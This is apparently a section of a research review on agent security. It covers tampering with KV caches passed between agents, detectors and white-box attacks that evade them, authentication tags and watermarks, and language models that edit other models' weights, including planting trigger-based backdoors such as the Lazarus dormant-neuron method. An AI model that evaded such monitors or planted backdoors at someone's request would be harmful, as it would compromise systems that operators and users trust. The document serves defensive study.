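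It would be safer for the target to process untrusted text itself. Existing mappers partly allow this, because the target can prefill new text that follows a converted cache. For example, the coding assistant could take over a trusted conversation as a cache and then read the web page as text. But no published mapper can yet attach a converted page to a cache the target already holds. The earlier Cache-to-Cache design, which Wang describes, combines the source's cache with one that the target computes from the same text. That might preserve more of the target's defences, but it loses the computation saved by skipping prefill.

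Mapping the cache saves little time for a single page. In Heo and colleagues' measurements, Qwen3-32B needed 1.15 seconds to prefill about 8,000 tokens, and the mapper needed 0.07 seconds. A coding assistant would lose about a second by letting its coordinator read the page itself, but the extra time would matter for a service that handles millions of pages.

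## Can a receiving model tell that a cache has been tampered with?

Most of the harm in the previous section occurred without tampering, because ordinary conversion was enough to weaken a model's refusals. An attacker who can change the numbers in a cache can do more, and the coordinator has little to check those numbers against. It could process the source text itself and compare the results, but that would repeat the work the handoff was meant to save, and sometimes the coordinator doesn't have the text. Cryptography can prove that a cache arrived as it was sent, but nobody has yet shown a reliable way to tell whether the sender put something harmful in it.

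### Specialists with separate evidence

Brito and Baquero studied a team of agents whose coordinator can't redo the specialists' work. Each specialist gets the question, some shared facts and some facts that no other specialist has. The specialist then sends the coordinator a short visible statement and its full KV cache. All the agents run on Qwen3-4B. The main test used 65 problems from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which no participant starts with all the evidence.

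The coordinator's answer matched the answer key exactly in 0.338 of cases (22 problems) with caches, compared with 0.231 (15 problems) when the specialists sent only text. Brito and Baquero note that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −0.015 to +0.231, includes zero. Their larger tests are more convincing. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, the scores were 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text. The benefit is probably real, although specialists allowed to write longer messages might have closed some of the gap.

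The coordinator also depended on individual caches. In a separate test on HiddenBench, removing one particular specialist turned 10 of 21 correct answers into wrong ones.

### Checking the statement

A verifier agent reads the specialists' visible statements and can remove a specialist it distrusts. But the coordinator answers from the cache, which need not match those statements. When Brito and Baquero replaced part of one specialist's cache with random numbers, accuracy fell to zero while the specialist's statement still looked plausible. Filtering specialists by their statements raised accuracy only to 0.154.

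The verifier did poorly even when the deception was in the text. In a test where one specialist per problem argued for a wrong answer, it removed 33 of the 65 deceptive specialists (51 per cent) and 89 of the 188 honest ones (47 per cent), so it did little better than chance at telling them apart.

### Looking for unusual numbers

A program can inspect the cache. Brito and Baquero first compared a simple statistic across the specialists' caches and rejected at most one outlier. This caught the random corruption in all 65 problems without rejecting an honest specialist, and accuracy recovered to 0.338. They chose the threshold after seeing the data, but the filter also worked on all 7,405 HotPotQA questions.

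The filter failed against a white-box attacker, who has the coordinator's weights and can compute a damaging change for each problem. Accuracy fell from 0.323 (21 correct answers) to 0.077 (5 correct), and the filter flagged none of the 65 altered caches. (The starting score is one problem lower than before because the attack series had its own clean run.) On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same kind of attack cut accuracy from 0.470 to 0.160, and the filter again detected nothing.

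A learned filter did no better. When the attacker took the filter into account, the filter rejected none of the altered caches and the coordinator scored 0.092. Dropping the same number of specialists at random gave a score of 0.108, a difference of one problem.

Changes computed for one problem in the white-box attack did much less damage on another, so the attacker needs the coordinator's weights to compute a new change for each problem. This would be much harder for an outsider to do against a closed model.

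### Attacks without hostile text

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found changes that do carry over to new problems. Their system passes caches along a chain of four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge that gives the final answer. They first attacked agents with ordinary text and recorded how the internal states differed from those in clean runs. They then added a typical difference to clean runs, which contained no hostile text. Without an attack, the system solved 87.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K.

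| What the researchers changed | Planner | Critic | Refiner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own activations | 0.693 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| The cache the agent handed on | 0.434 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| The same cache, with a random change of equal size | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.723 |

The control in the last row shows that most of the damage came from the content of the change rather than its size. In a second control, Wang and colleagues used differences between clean runs, including runs that had gone wrong naturally, and these also did far less harm. They excluded settings in which more than 2 per cent of the maths answers were missing or garbled, so the damage consisted mostly of well-formed wrong answers. On 113 new problems, altered handoffs kept 92 per cent of their effect.

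The table shows the strongest setting of each attack. Across all valid settings, accuracy averaged 0.740 for altered caches and 0.860 for altered activations. But a method trained specifically to produce wrong answers cut accuracy to between 0.195 and 0.292 when it changed activations, and to between 0.027 and 0.195 when it changed the handoffs.

According to Wang and colleagues, handoffs are more exposed because an inherited cache enters the next agent's computation directly, whereas an agent that reads a message can reinterpret or correct it. In the text version of their system, tampering with an agent's standing instructions did more damage than tampering with messages. Handoffs are probably also more exposed because the receiving agent consults the cache again for every token it writes.

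Operators should check a cache's values as well as its keys, because changing the values alone can sharply reduce accuracy. The main results suggest that it has almost no effect, but an appendix lists large losses for what appear to be some of the same settings. A later test by another team cut accuracy from 92.4 to 43.2 per cent this way.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector that compares simple statistics of each layer with those from clean runs. It caught 84.9 per cent of the weakest cache changes made with the method in the table and 94.4 per cent of those twice as strong, and it wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of clean caches. It was much worse at detecting changes to activations. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it, and Brito and Baquero's first filter had even better results before the attacker adapted.

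False alarms would be a problem even without adaptive attackers. If a share r of all caches has been altered, and the detector flags a share d of the altered caches and a share f of the clean ones, then

share of flagged caches that are altered = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

If one cache in a thousand has been altered, a detector with a detection rate of d = 0.944 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.044 would be right in only about 2 per cent of its alarms. It might help an investigator decide where to look first, but a system that rejected every flagged cache would mostly discard unaltered ones.

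### How a message authentication code works

A message authentication code is a cryptographic tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. Brito and Baquero used a standard type called HMAC-SHA256. The steps are:

1. The operator gives the same secret key K to the software that runs the specialist and the software that runs the coordinator.
2. When the specialist finishes, its software puts the cache through SHA-256, a public function that reduces data of any length to a 32-byte digest. Changing one bit of the cache gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find another cache with the same one.
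3. The software writes a manifest, a short record of what it is sending, and computes a tag from the manifest and K.
4. It sends the cache, the statement, the manifest and the tag.
5. The coordinator's software computes the digest of the cache it received, checks every entry in the manifest, and computes the tag again. If anything differs, it rejects the cache before the model uses it.

A digest alone would not be enough, because an attacker who replaced the cache could replace the digest too. The tag prevents this, since computing it requires K:

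tag = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ manifest))

H is SHA-256, a and b are fixed public constants, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The formula uses H twice because with the simpler H(K ‖ manifest), an attacker who has seen one valid tag can add text to the end of the manifest and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing K.

The manifest in Brito and Baquero's system ties together the specialist's identity, the session and problem, the model, a digest of the visible statement, a technical description of the cache, and a digest of the cache. The session entry stops an attacker from reusing an old cache, and the statement digest stops them from pairing an honest cache with someone else's statement.

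The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These counts come from a replay of earlier experiments, for which Brito and Baquero had kept descriptions of the caches but not every byte. In separate tests on actual cache data, the check rejected a cache if a single number had been changed or the wrong key was used. These results show that the software works as designed, but its security depends on the cryptography and on keeping K secret.

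### A cache altered in transit, and one its sender corrupted

Suppose the coding assistant's subagent reads the bug report's web page and returns a cache. In one case, the subagent works correctly, but someone with access to the storage system alters the cache before the coordinator loads it. In the other, the company has installed a tampered checkpoint as the subagent, which computes a harmful cache itself.

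| What the coordinator checks | Cache altered in transit | Harmful cache from a compromised subagent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender, session and model in the manifest | As expected | As expected |
| Digest of the visible statement | Matches | Matches |
| Digest of the cache | Does not match | Matches |
| Tag | Valid, unless the attacker rewrote the digest to match | Valid |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted |

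The attacker in the storage system can't pass both checks. If the attacker leaves the manifest alone, the digest won't match the changed cache, and if the attacker corrects the digest, the tag is no longer valid. The compromised subagent passes both checks because it holds the real key. Even the model entry only records which model the sender claims to be running.

It is plausible that an attacker could alter a cache in transit. vLLM's *Security* guide describes traffic between machines, including cache transfers, as "insecure by default" and tells operators to use an isolated network. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277*, a flaw in vLLM allowed unauthorised access to caches over the network. Red Hat rated it moderate because the danger depended on how operators had configured their networks. MITRE's *CVE-2025-47277* lists the flaw as affecting only one transfer option in versions 0.6.5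 to 0.8.4. Neither entry describes anyone using the flaw to tamper with a cache.

A tag also can't protect a cache from changes made after the check. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) overwrote part of the cache with one computed from a different topic while Qwen3 models were writing. This steered the answers although the visible prompt stayed the same. The coordinator's software therefore has to check a cache just before use and then keep it in memory that other programs can't write to.

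Some caches are harmful even though nobody tampered with them and the sender was not compromised. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) reports harmful influence from reasoning that a model wrote itself and the system later discarded, although part of its effect remained in the cache. Proof of origin would only confirm that the system had produced this cache. Authenticating a cache also doesn't stop a mapper from weakening refusals. And a tag identifies the key that an agent used, but not what that agent is entitled to request.

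### A watermark in the cache

In the preprint *KVMARK*, Marjan Beheshti and Ronghua Xu propose a watermark that puts the proof inside the cache instead of beside it. The sender adds a tiny amount α to some of the numbers and subtracts it from others, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. If x is an original number and s is +1 or −1 according to the pattern, the marked number is x + αs. The verifier multiplies it by s again:

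(x + αs)·s = xs + α

The xs terms largely cancel over thousands of numbers because their signs are random, while the α terms add up. The verifier turns the result into a score and accepts the cache if the score exceeds 0.01. Across 1,500 handoffs, the score was always at least 0.291 with the right key and never above 0.007 with a wrong one. The mark didn't noticeably affect accuracy.

The preprint calls the watermark fragile, meaning that harmful tampering should destroy it. But it also claims that the watermark was detected 100 per cent of the time under every attack tested, so the watermark survived the tampering. Because the rule accepts any cache that contains the watermark, it would accept these tampered caches.

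| Cache | Watermark score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarked, otherwise unaltered | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Rounded to 8 bits to save space | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Altered with a method from Wang and colleagues | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Altered with strong noise | 0.036 | 1.0% |

All four caches pass. The 100 per cent figure is the share of tampered caches in which the verifier still recognised the mark, and which the system would therefore have accepted. A threshold of 0.29 would reject the cache with strong noise, but not the one with the change in the third row, which left accuracy at 1.4 per cent. That change lowered the score less than harmless rounding did, so any threshold that rejected it would also reject the rounded cache.

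*KVMARK* also reports identifying all 17 layers an attacker had altered, with no false alarms among the other 19. It did this by comparing altered caches with clean copies of the same caches. A coordinator has no clean copy, and if it had one, it could detect tampering by direct comparison, without a watermark.

The evidence is better for two other uses of the watermark. If the secret pattern depends on the question, the watermark can stop an attacker from reusing an old cache for a new question. Only 1 of 500 such attempts passed. The watermark can also reveal when an agent in the middle of a chain ignores its input and makes something up. Agents normally add to the cache without removing anything, so the planner's mark should still be there at the end. When a later agent had discarded the planner's work, the verifier found the mark in at most 5 of 500 cases. Ordinary tags could probably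 detect this more exactly if the planner tagged its part of the cache and the last agent checked that those bytes were still there.

The scheme assumes that all agents run on models of the same design, that the operator's master key stays secret, and that nobody removes tokens from the cache, which would shift the pattern. Each agent holds its own key, so a compromised agent that reads its input and then writes harmful content can still mark its cache correctly. The current code is also slow, taking 0.38 seconds to mark and check a cache of 14 tokens. The time grows in proportion to length, so the roughly 1,900 tokens in each of Brito and Baquero's problems would take about 50 seconds. According to the preprint, better code should be much faster.

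The tag is the better choice for detecting changes in transit because it detects a change of any size. The receiver would also reject a harmlessly rounded cache, so the sender has to finish any compression before computing the tag.

### Rejecting a cache or falling back to text

When a specialist fails the check, the coordinator can leave it out or use its visible statement instead of its cache. Brito and Baquero compared these policies by treating one specialist per problem as having failed.

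| What the coordinator used | HiddenBench, 65 problems | HotPotQA, 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All caches, no attack | 0.323 | 0.470 |
| All caches, one altered by the white-box attacker | 0.077 | 0.160 |
| The other specialists' caches only | 0.338 | 0.450 |
| The other caches and the failed specialist's statement | 0.185 | 0.460 |

Rejecting the altered cache and falling back to text were both better than using it. On HiddenBench, rejection was also much better than falling back to text, perhaps because a short statement gives a specialist's conclusion without the evidence behind it. On HotPotQA, the two policies differed by one question.

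Rejecting a cache probably does more harm than the almost negligible amount seen here. The researchers always removed the last specialist in their list, whose evidence may often have been unnecessary. In the coding example, the subagent may be the only one that has read the bug report, so a coordinator that rejected its cache would have to guess at the fix.

An attacker can also exploit either policy. Even without being able to forge a tag, they can spoil a cache by changing one bit, and can choose which specialist to exclude. If the coordinator always falls back to text, the same change forces it onto a channel that may be easier to attack (a downgrade attack). The fallback text needs its own valid tag, because whoever altered the cache may have altered the text too.

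Asking the sender for the cache again is a sensible first step, since the fault may have been an accident. If the second copy also fails, the coding assistant's coordinator can fetch the web page and process it with its own weights, which avoids the damaged channel and adds about a second. Brito and Baquero's coordinator can't do this, because only the specialist holds the evidence.

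## How well can a language model edit another model's weights?

Altered weights can affect every answer a model gives, not only those that draw on an altered cache. Until recently, people could change a model's weights only by training it or using an editing method that specialists had designed. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a language model could work out the changes itself. Other groups have since tried to repeat and measure this, mostly in preprints from the same month.

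### Training, model editing and weight-space programming

In ordinary training, software runs a model on examples and measures its error, L. It works out how L would change if each weight w rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient, and η sets the step size. The software repeats this update thousands or millions of times, and nobody chooses the value of any particular weight.

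Model editing changes selected weights directly. ROME, a well-known early method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one of the model's weight matrices as a lookup table. The input is a vector that represents a subject, such as a landmark, and the output is a vector that carries facts about it, such as its city. ROME changes the matrix so that the same input produces a different output. People designed this procedure, and it still uses gradients for one step. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explains that such methods find target outputs by gradient optimisation and combine them with statistics from the model's ordinary runs.

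ROME makes a rank-one update. In its simplest form, an update that makes the matrix W turn the input k into the output v is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose that k = (1, 1) and the desired output is v = (4, 5). The original matrix gives (2, 1), so the output has to rise by (2, 4). Since kᵀk = 2, the formula gives:

| | Original matrix | Update | New matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
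| Bottom row | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (4, 5), as intended. It still turns (1, −1) into (2, −1), because that input is at right angles to k. But the input (1, 0) overlaps with k, so its output unintentionally changes from (2, 0) to (3, 2). ROME uses its statistics to keep such side effects small.

The update has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of the same row, here (1, 1). In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-one update can change a million weights, but specifying it takes only 2,000 numbers.

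In weight-space programming, an editor model receives another model's weights and a request in ordinary language, then selects which weights to change and how. The procedure is not fixed, so the editor may apply a rank-one update, rescale part of a layer or set individual weights directly.

### The original experiment

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab introduced the term "weight-space programming" in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). In their most widely reported experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 0.8 billion weights. The small model tended to repeat itself when reasoning about mathematics. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of its first 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

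Astra could read and change the weights in a Python environment. It could also test its edits on questions from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, in up to 50 rounds of forward passes (runs of the model without training). It never saw the test questions (*Self-WSP*, 2026). The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, describes the edit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the activations, which layers 15 and 19 were writing. It subtracted that direction from 64 columns of a weight matrix in each of the two layers. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed

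2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights

or 0.016 per cent of the model. The score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93 to 33.1 per cent.

The edit probably let the model finish answers it could already work out, rather than teaching it any mathematics. Astra's best attempt to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent.

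The post covers eight experiments, most with one to four attempts. In one, Astra repaired a network that steered a simulated car into a ramp, using a single reply and no test runs. Kundu found no stated grading rules or controls in the post, although it describes the results as early and the logs are public.

### Repeating the edit

Kundu gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and limited how many batches of 64 practice problems it could run. The MATH-500 score rose from 6.7 per cent to 51.4 per cent with a limit of 10 batches, 55.2 per cent with 25 and 58.1 per cent with 50. API calls for all ten of Kundu's experiments cost $83.38.

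Claude fixed the problem in a different place, by making the model more likely to stop reasoning and less likely to write "Wait", and by rescaling the numbers from which the model chooses its next token. The rescaling has the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The rescaling alone raised the score to between 20.9 and 22.1 per cent, and a user could presumably have got that part of the gain by raising the temperature.

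In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B again, but barred it from changing the output parts that Claude had changed. Three separate searches raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The best edit changed 1,023 weights, all in one column, while the weakest changed over a million through a rank-one update. A change to a single column also has rank one, so the difference in gains must come from which direction each edit changed and for which inputs.

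All three edits were in layer 23. So an editor can reduce the repetition in at least three places in this model, which makes the problem easier to solve than one with a single correct answer.

The best mathematics edit also raised the score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.10 points, compared with 17.11 for an edit that Astra made specifically for SciBench. This result also suggests that the edits removed a general obstacle.

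### IWIBench

von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, tested a wider range of changes to text behaviour. The benchmark has ten types of task, and the model to be edited is usually Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights. In one task, the editor has to make "saffron" mean a cube, so that the edited model says a saffron has six faces. Others involve replacing an outdated fact, avoiding a word, or answering in French by default.

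The editor has four tools, which read weights, write weights, generate answers and inspect the model's internal numbers. It can't run Python or compute gradients. It may generate answers to at most 64 prompts in eight calls. When it has submitted its edit, the benchmark tests the edited model on new questions:

reward = max(0, (e − b) / (1 − b)) × r

Here b and e are the shares of target questions that the model gets right before and after the edit, and r is the share of previously correct control answers that stay correct after it. If an edit raises the target score from 20 to 60 per cent and keeps 95 per cent of the previously correct control answers correct, the reward is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

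| Editor | Reward | Target answers correct, out of 551 | Control answers kept, out of 2,288 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 0 | 104 | 2,288 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium reasoning | 0.460 | 284 | 2,222 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.436 | 251 | 2,268 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.215 | 225 | 2,126 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.055 | 107 | 2,141 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.046 | 115 | 2,060 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.014 | 85 | 2,288 |

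More reasoning didn't consistently help GPT-6.1 Sol. Several editors succeeded in teaching the model they edited new word meanings and new labels for categories, but none got it to return data in a required format by default. Each editor tried each of the 30 tasks only once, with three tasks per type, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The gap between the best and worst editors is still too large to dismiss.

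### WeightBench

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. The benchmark is stricter about how an editor finds its answer. Editors work in an isolated environment that meters their calculations, and they may run the network only as far as each task permits. An automated audit looks for 28 signs of rule-breaking, such as hidden training. The score is

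S = gain × e^(−αD) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

The gain measures success at the task, D is the loss on unrelated tests, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets that the editor used. The constant α is about 2.23, so a loss of 10 percentage points on unrelated tests cuts the score by a fifth.

| Track | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
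| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.656 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.187 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from nothing | 0.829 | 0.569 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Mean of the five tracks | 0.535 | 0.466 | 0.215 | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Opus 0.546 on the 38 tasks that both attempted. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing at recognising impossible edits, so they couldn't distinguish a blocked ability from one the network had never learned.

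All scores are lower bounds, because a run that the audit flags counts as zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed any of the flagged runs. This may have lowered Opus's scores more than Sonnet's, since the audit flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and only one of Sonnet's.

### Why the studies disagree

Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents "cannot yet patch language models", which seems to contradict the successful edits of Qwen. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

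| Study | Model edited | Task | Test runs allowed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takehi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Mathematics, with frequent repetition | 50 rounds on practice questions | +40.2 points |
| Kundu | Qwen3.5-0.8B | The same | 10 to 50 batches of 64 questions | +44.7 to +51.4 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B and 9B | Seven benchmarks | 50 requests per search | Up to +36.7 points on the small model and +3.0 on the large one; 6 of 16 searches kept the original weights |
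| von Csefalvay and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Ten types of text behaviour | 64 generated answers | Best reward 0.460 |
| Marasini and colleagues | Networks of up to 7 billion weights | Repairs, including repetition | Limited by task, with a penalty for use | Opus 0.404 on repairs |

The finding in WeightBench needs qualification. Opus scored above zero on three of the four tasks involving repetitive reasoning, and Sonnet on one. The repairs fell well short of the reference solutions, but for half of the benchmark's tasks, those solutions relied on access the editors didn't have, such as training on sample prompts.

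Differences in feedback probably explain much of the disagreement. With 50 batches, Kundu's editor could see how the model answered 3,200 practice questions, while an editor in IWIBench could generate 64 answers. Chance also matters. One of Hu and colleagues' three searches gained only 5 points, so an average over a few runs will look worse than a single successful run.

The effect of model size is harder to separate from the effect of the type of fault. The 9-billion-weight model already solved 97.7 per cent of MATH-500, so it had almost no room to improve there. It scored only 34.57 per cent on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions. Astra still found no edit worth keeping for either that model or the small one, so a low score alone does not mean that an editor can find a useful change.

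Some successful edits add new associations to a model. IWIBench's editors gave words new meanings and changed individual facts, though these tasks only connect concepts the model already has. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) claims to match ordinary training on six tasks, for which each editor had sixteen worked examples. An editor seems able to install a simple association or remove an obstacle, but nobody has shown that it can install a complex skill in a language model.

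### Search or understanding?

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tests how well Claude Opus 5.5 reads weights and raises the possibility that an editor with 50 rounds of testing could succeed by trying changes and keeping whatever works. In the reading test, Claude received the weights of small image classifiers and had no tools. It correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles, but it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, Claude still found the four that belonged together, but it got all four names wrong because it gave the names that the usual order would suggest.

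So Claude recognised a real pattern in the weights and filled in its meaning from memory. Ahmed did not test editing and does not claim to refute Takehi and colleagues. Kundu's results were similarly mixed. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when asked which language each of three small text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of them had learned English.

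Conventional methods may also edit weights better than a language model does. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, reports that Salloum and Ali's optimiser, which uses no language model, improved on Astra's repair of a language model while using fewer forward passes. However, they designed the optimiser from Astra's published logs. Their result suggests that a language model isn't needed once someone knows where the fault is and what kind of change helps, but it doesn't show that the optimiser would have found the fault unaided.

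*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) replaces the language model that edits the weights with a fixed series of measurements and repairs. This procedure chose the right type of repair 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for a language model with the same tools. This result also calls for caution, because that language model had 27 billion weights and is presumably much weaker than Astra or Opus, and because a person had already worked out which repairs to offer.

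Blind search is a poor way to find working weights. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) tried an evolutionary search, which keeps random changes that improve the score, on six faulty networks. The search had repaired none after 1,000 tests and one after 10,000, although changing two of the 1,218 weights would have been enough. Oksanen had two language models write a 253-weight network that steers a tractor, starting with every weight at zero. Both produced a working controller within 25 simulated tests, and an evolutionary search found none. But when one of the language models had to repair a trained network without any simulation, it succeeded only occasionally.

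The editors therefore seem to use their knowledge of how networks usually work to decide where to look, and test their ideas to find out which are right. In Hu and colleagues' best mathematics search, Astra used 32 of its 50 requests to generate answers and 18 to inspect the model's internal numbers. How an editor finds a working change matters for security mainly because an editor that relies on testing needs a copy of the model it can run.

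### What the capability changes for security

Changing a model on purpose now takes less expertise. Someone who can't set up a training run or apply a method like ROME can describe the desired change to a capable editor model and pay to use it. But the best editors are commercial services, whose providers may refuse harmful requests, and the open models in IWIBench were much worse editors.

The attacker still has to get the edited weights into the system the victim uses. With an open model, the attacker can edit and test a copy privately, but the victim must then install it. With a closed model, the attacker would need to break in or have help from an insider. An attacker with that access could already replace the checkpoint with one altered by ordinary training, so a language model's ability to edit weights adds more to the number of people who could carry out such an attack than to the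 harm they could do.

Direct editing may be less conspicuous than training, which an operator might notice from its heavy use of data-centre chips. The 1,023 weights in Hu and colleagues' best edit take up about 2 kB of a 1.6 GB model. An attacker could prepare an edit of that size on a public copy of the model, and a hijacked agent with permission to write to the checkpoint file could apply it in moments. Agents that run or maintain models should therefore have read-only access to checkpoints unless their task is to change them. The software that loads a checkpoint can catch such an edit by comparing the checkpoint's digest with one that the publisher has signed.

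## Can a model plant a backdoor in another model, and can it be found?

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant downloads the checkpoint for its cheap subagent from a public repository. Before the download, an attacker with write access to the checkpoint asked a language model, in ordinary words, to edit it to add a hidden behaviour. The editor model is no longer involved when the company uses the file. The subagent's software and standing instructions are genuine, and it works normally until the attacker's trigger appears in its context. The trigger can be a harmless-looking string on a web page, so a filter that searches for planted instructions would find none.

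*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) names two groups who could alter a checkpoint before anyone uses it: third parties who publish modified copies of open models, and employees of the company that develops a model. The first threat is realistic because many users run a third party's compressed, retrained or merged copy instead of the original release.

A backdoor should affect the model's behaviour only when the trigger is present. A classifier that called every review negative would have an attack success rate of 100 per cent on positive reviews, but its owner would soon discard it. Researchers therefore also report how often the behaviour appears without the trigger and how well the model still performs its ordinary task.

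### Three studies from November 2026

Three preprints from the same month tested how far language models can help an attacker. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to edit three networks. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one inexpensive model edit three small language models. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed a method they call Lazarus from an idea that a Claude agent had found.

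| Study | Editor | Target | Access during editing | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Five language models | A digit recogniser, a photo classifier and a news classifier | Weights, but no task data, test runs or gradients | 100% for five, four and one of the editors respectively |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Three language models of 0.8 to 3 billion weights, used to classify reviews | Weights, several hundred labelled reviews and limited test runs, but no gradients | 99.2% on average over 18 sessions |
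| Zeng and colleagues | A fixed procedure based on the agent's idea | Three language models of 8 to 31 billion weights, used as command-line agents | Weights, recorded agent sessions and a short gradient refinement | 98.8 to 99.7% on the 8-billion model, 51.0 to 83.7% on Qwen3.6-27B |

GPT-6 Astra changed six of the tiny digit recogniser's roughly 235,000 weights, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 94.99 per cent. On the photo classifier, four editors succeeded, but some did obvious damage. Astra's edit lowered accuracy on ordinary photos from 92.0 to 90.5 per cent, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's lowered it to 69.5 per cent.

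Only Astra succeeded on the news classifier, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. With the trigger present, the edited model put all 1,710 test articles in the category the attacker wanted. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.8 to 94.5 per cent. No other editor got more than 3.5 per cent of triggered articles into the attacker's category, and two of them also made the classifier much worse at its normal task. Wang and colleagues don't have complete records of every attempt, so their results show that these edits are possible, but not how often a request succeeds or how often an editor refuses.

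Astra never ran the networks it edited, so an attacker with a strong enough editor may not need to test an edit. Testing seems to matter a lot for a weaker editor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached only 3.45 per cent on the news classifier without test runs, but it was the editor in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' successful sessions, which allowed them. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

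In those sessions, the editor used the test runs to make the backdoor more precise. The editor had to make a model call positive reviews negative when they contained one exact marker, but not when they contained any of several similar strings. Its first attempts also responded to the similar strings, raising the error rate on those reviews by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst cases. After an average of 3.8 revisions, the worst increase was below 4 points. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average. The backdoor also worked 97.6 per cent of the time on reviews from a website the editor hadn't used.

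DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did badly on IWIBench but succeeded here. An attacker may therefore be able to plant a simple backdoor using an open model on their own machine, where no provider can refuse the request.

Lazarus relies on dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing to a network's ordinary answers, so an attacker can give them a new function without much effect on anything else. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, found this idea in February 2026. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere about it, then spent several months developing the method and ways to detect it.

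Editing seven neurons out of more than 12,000 was enough to plant a backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work. With 23 training examples, the model predicted the attacker's command in 98.8 per cent of recorded sessions that contained the trigger. With six neurons edited, the rate on Qwen3.6-27B was 51.0 per cent with 23 examples and 83.7 per cent with about 2,400.

### Wrong labels and harmful commands

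Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested only classification. They scored a language model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to a few permitted labels. A wrong label can do harm, for example in a filter that decides which messages reach an agent. But changing which of two words a model chooses is much easier than making it write a complete command in the exact format its software requires.

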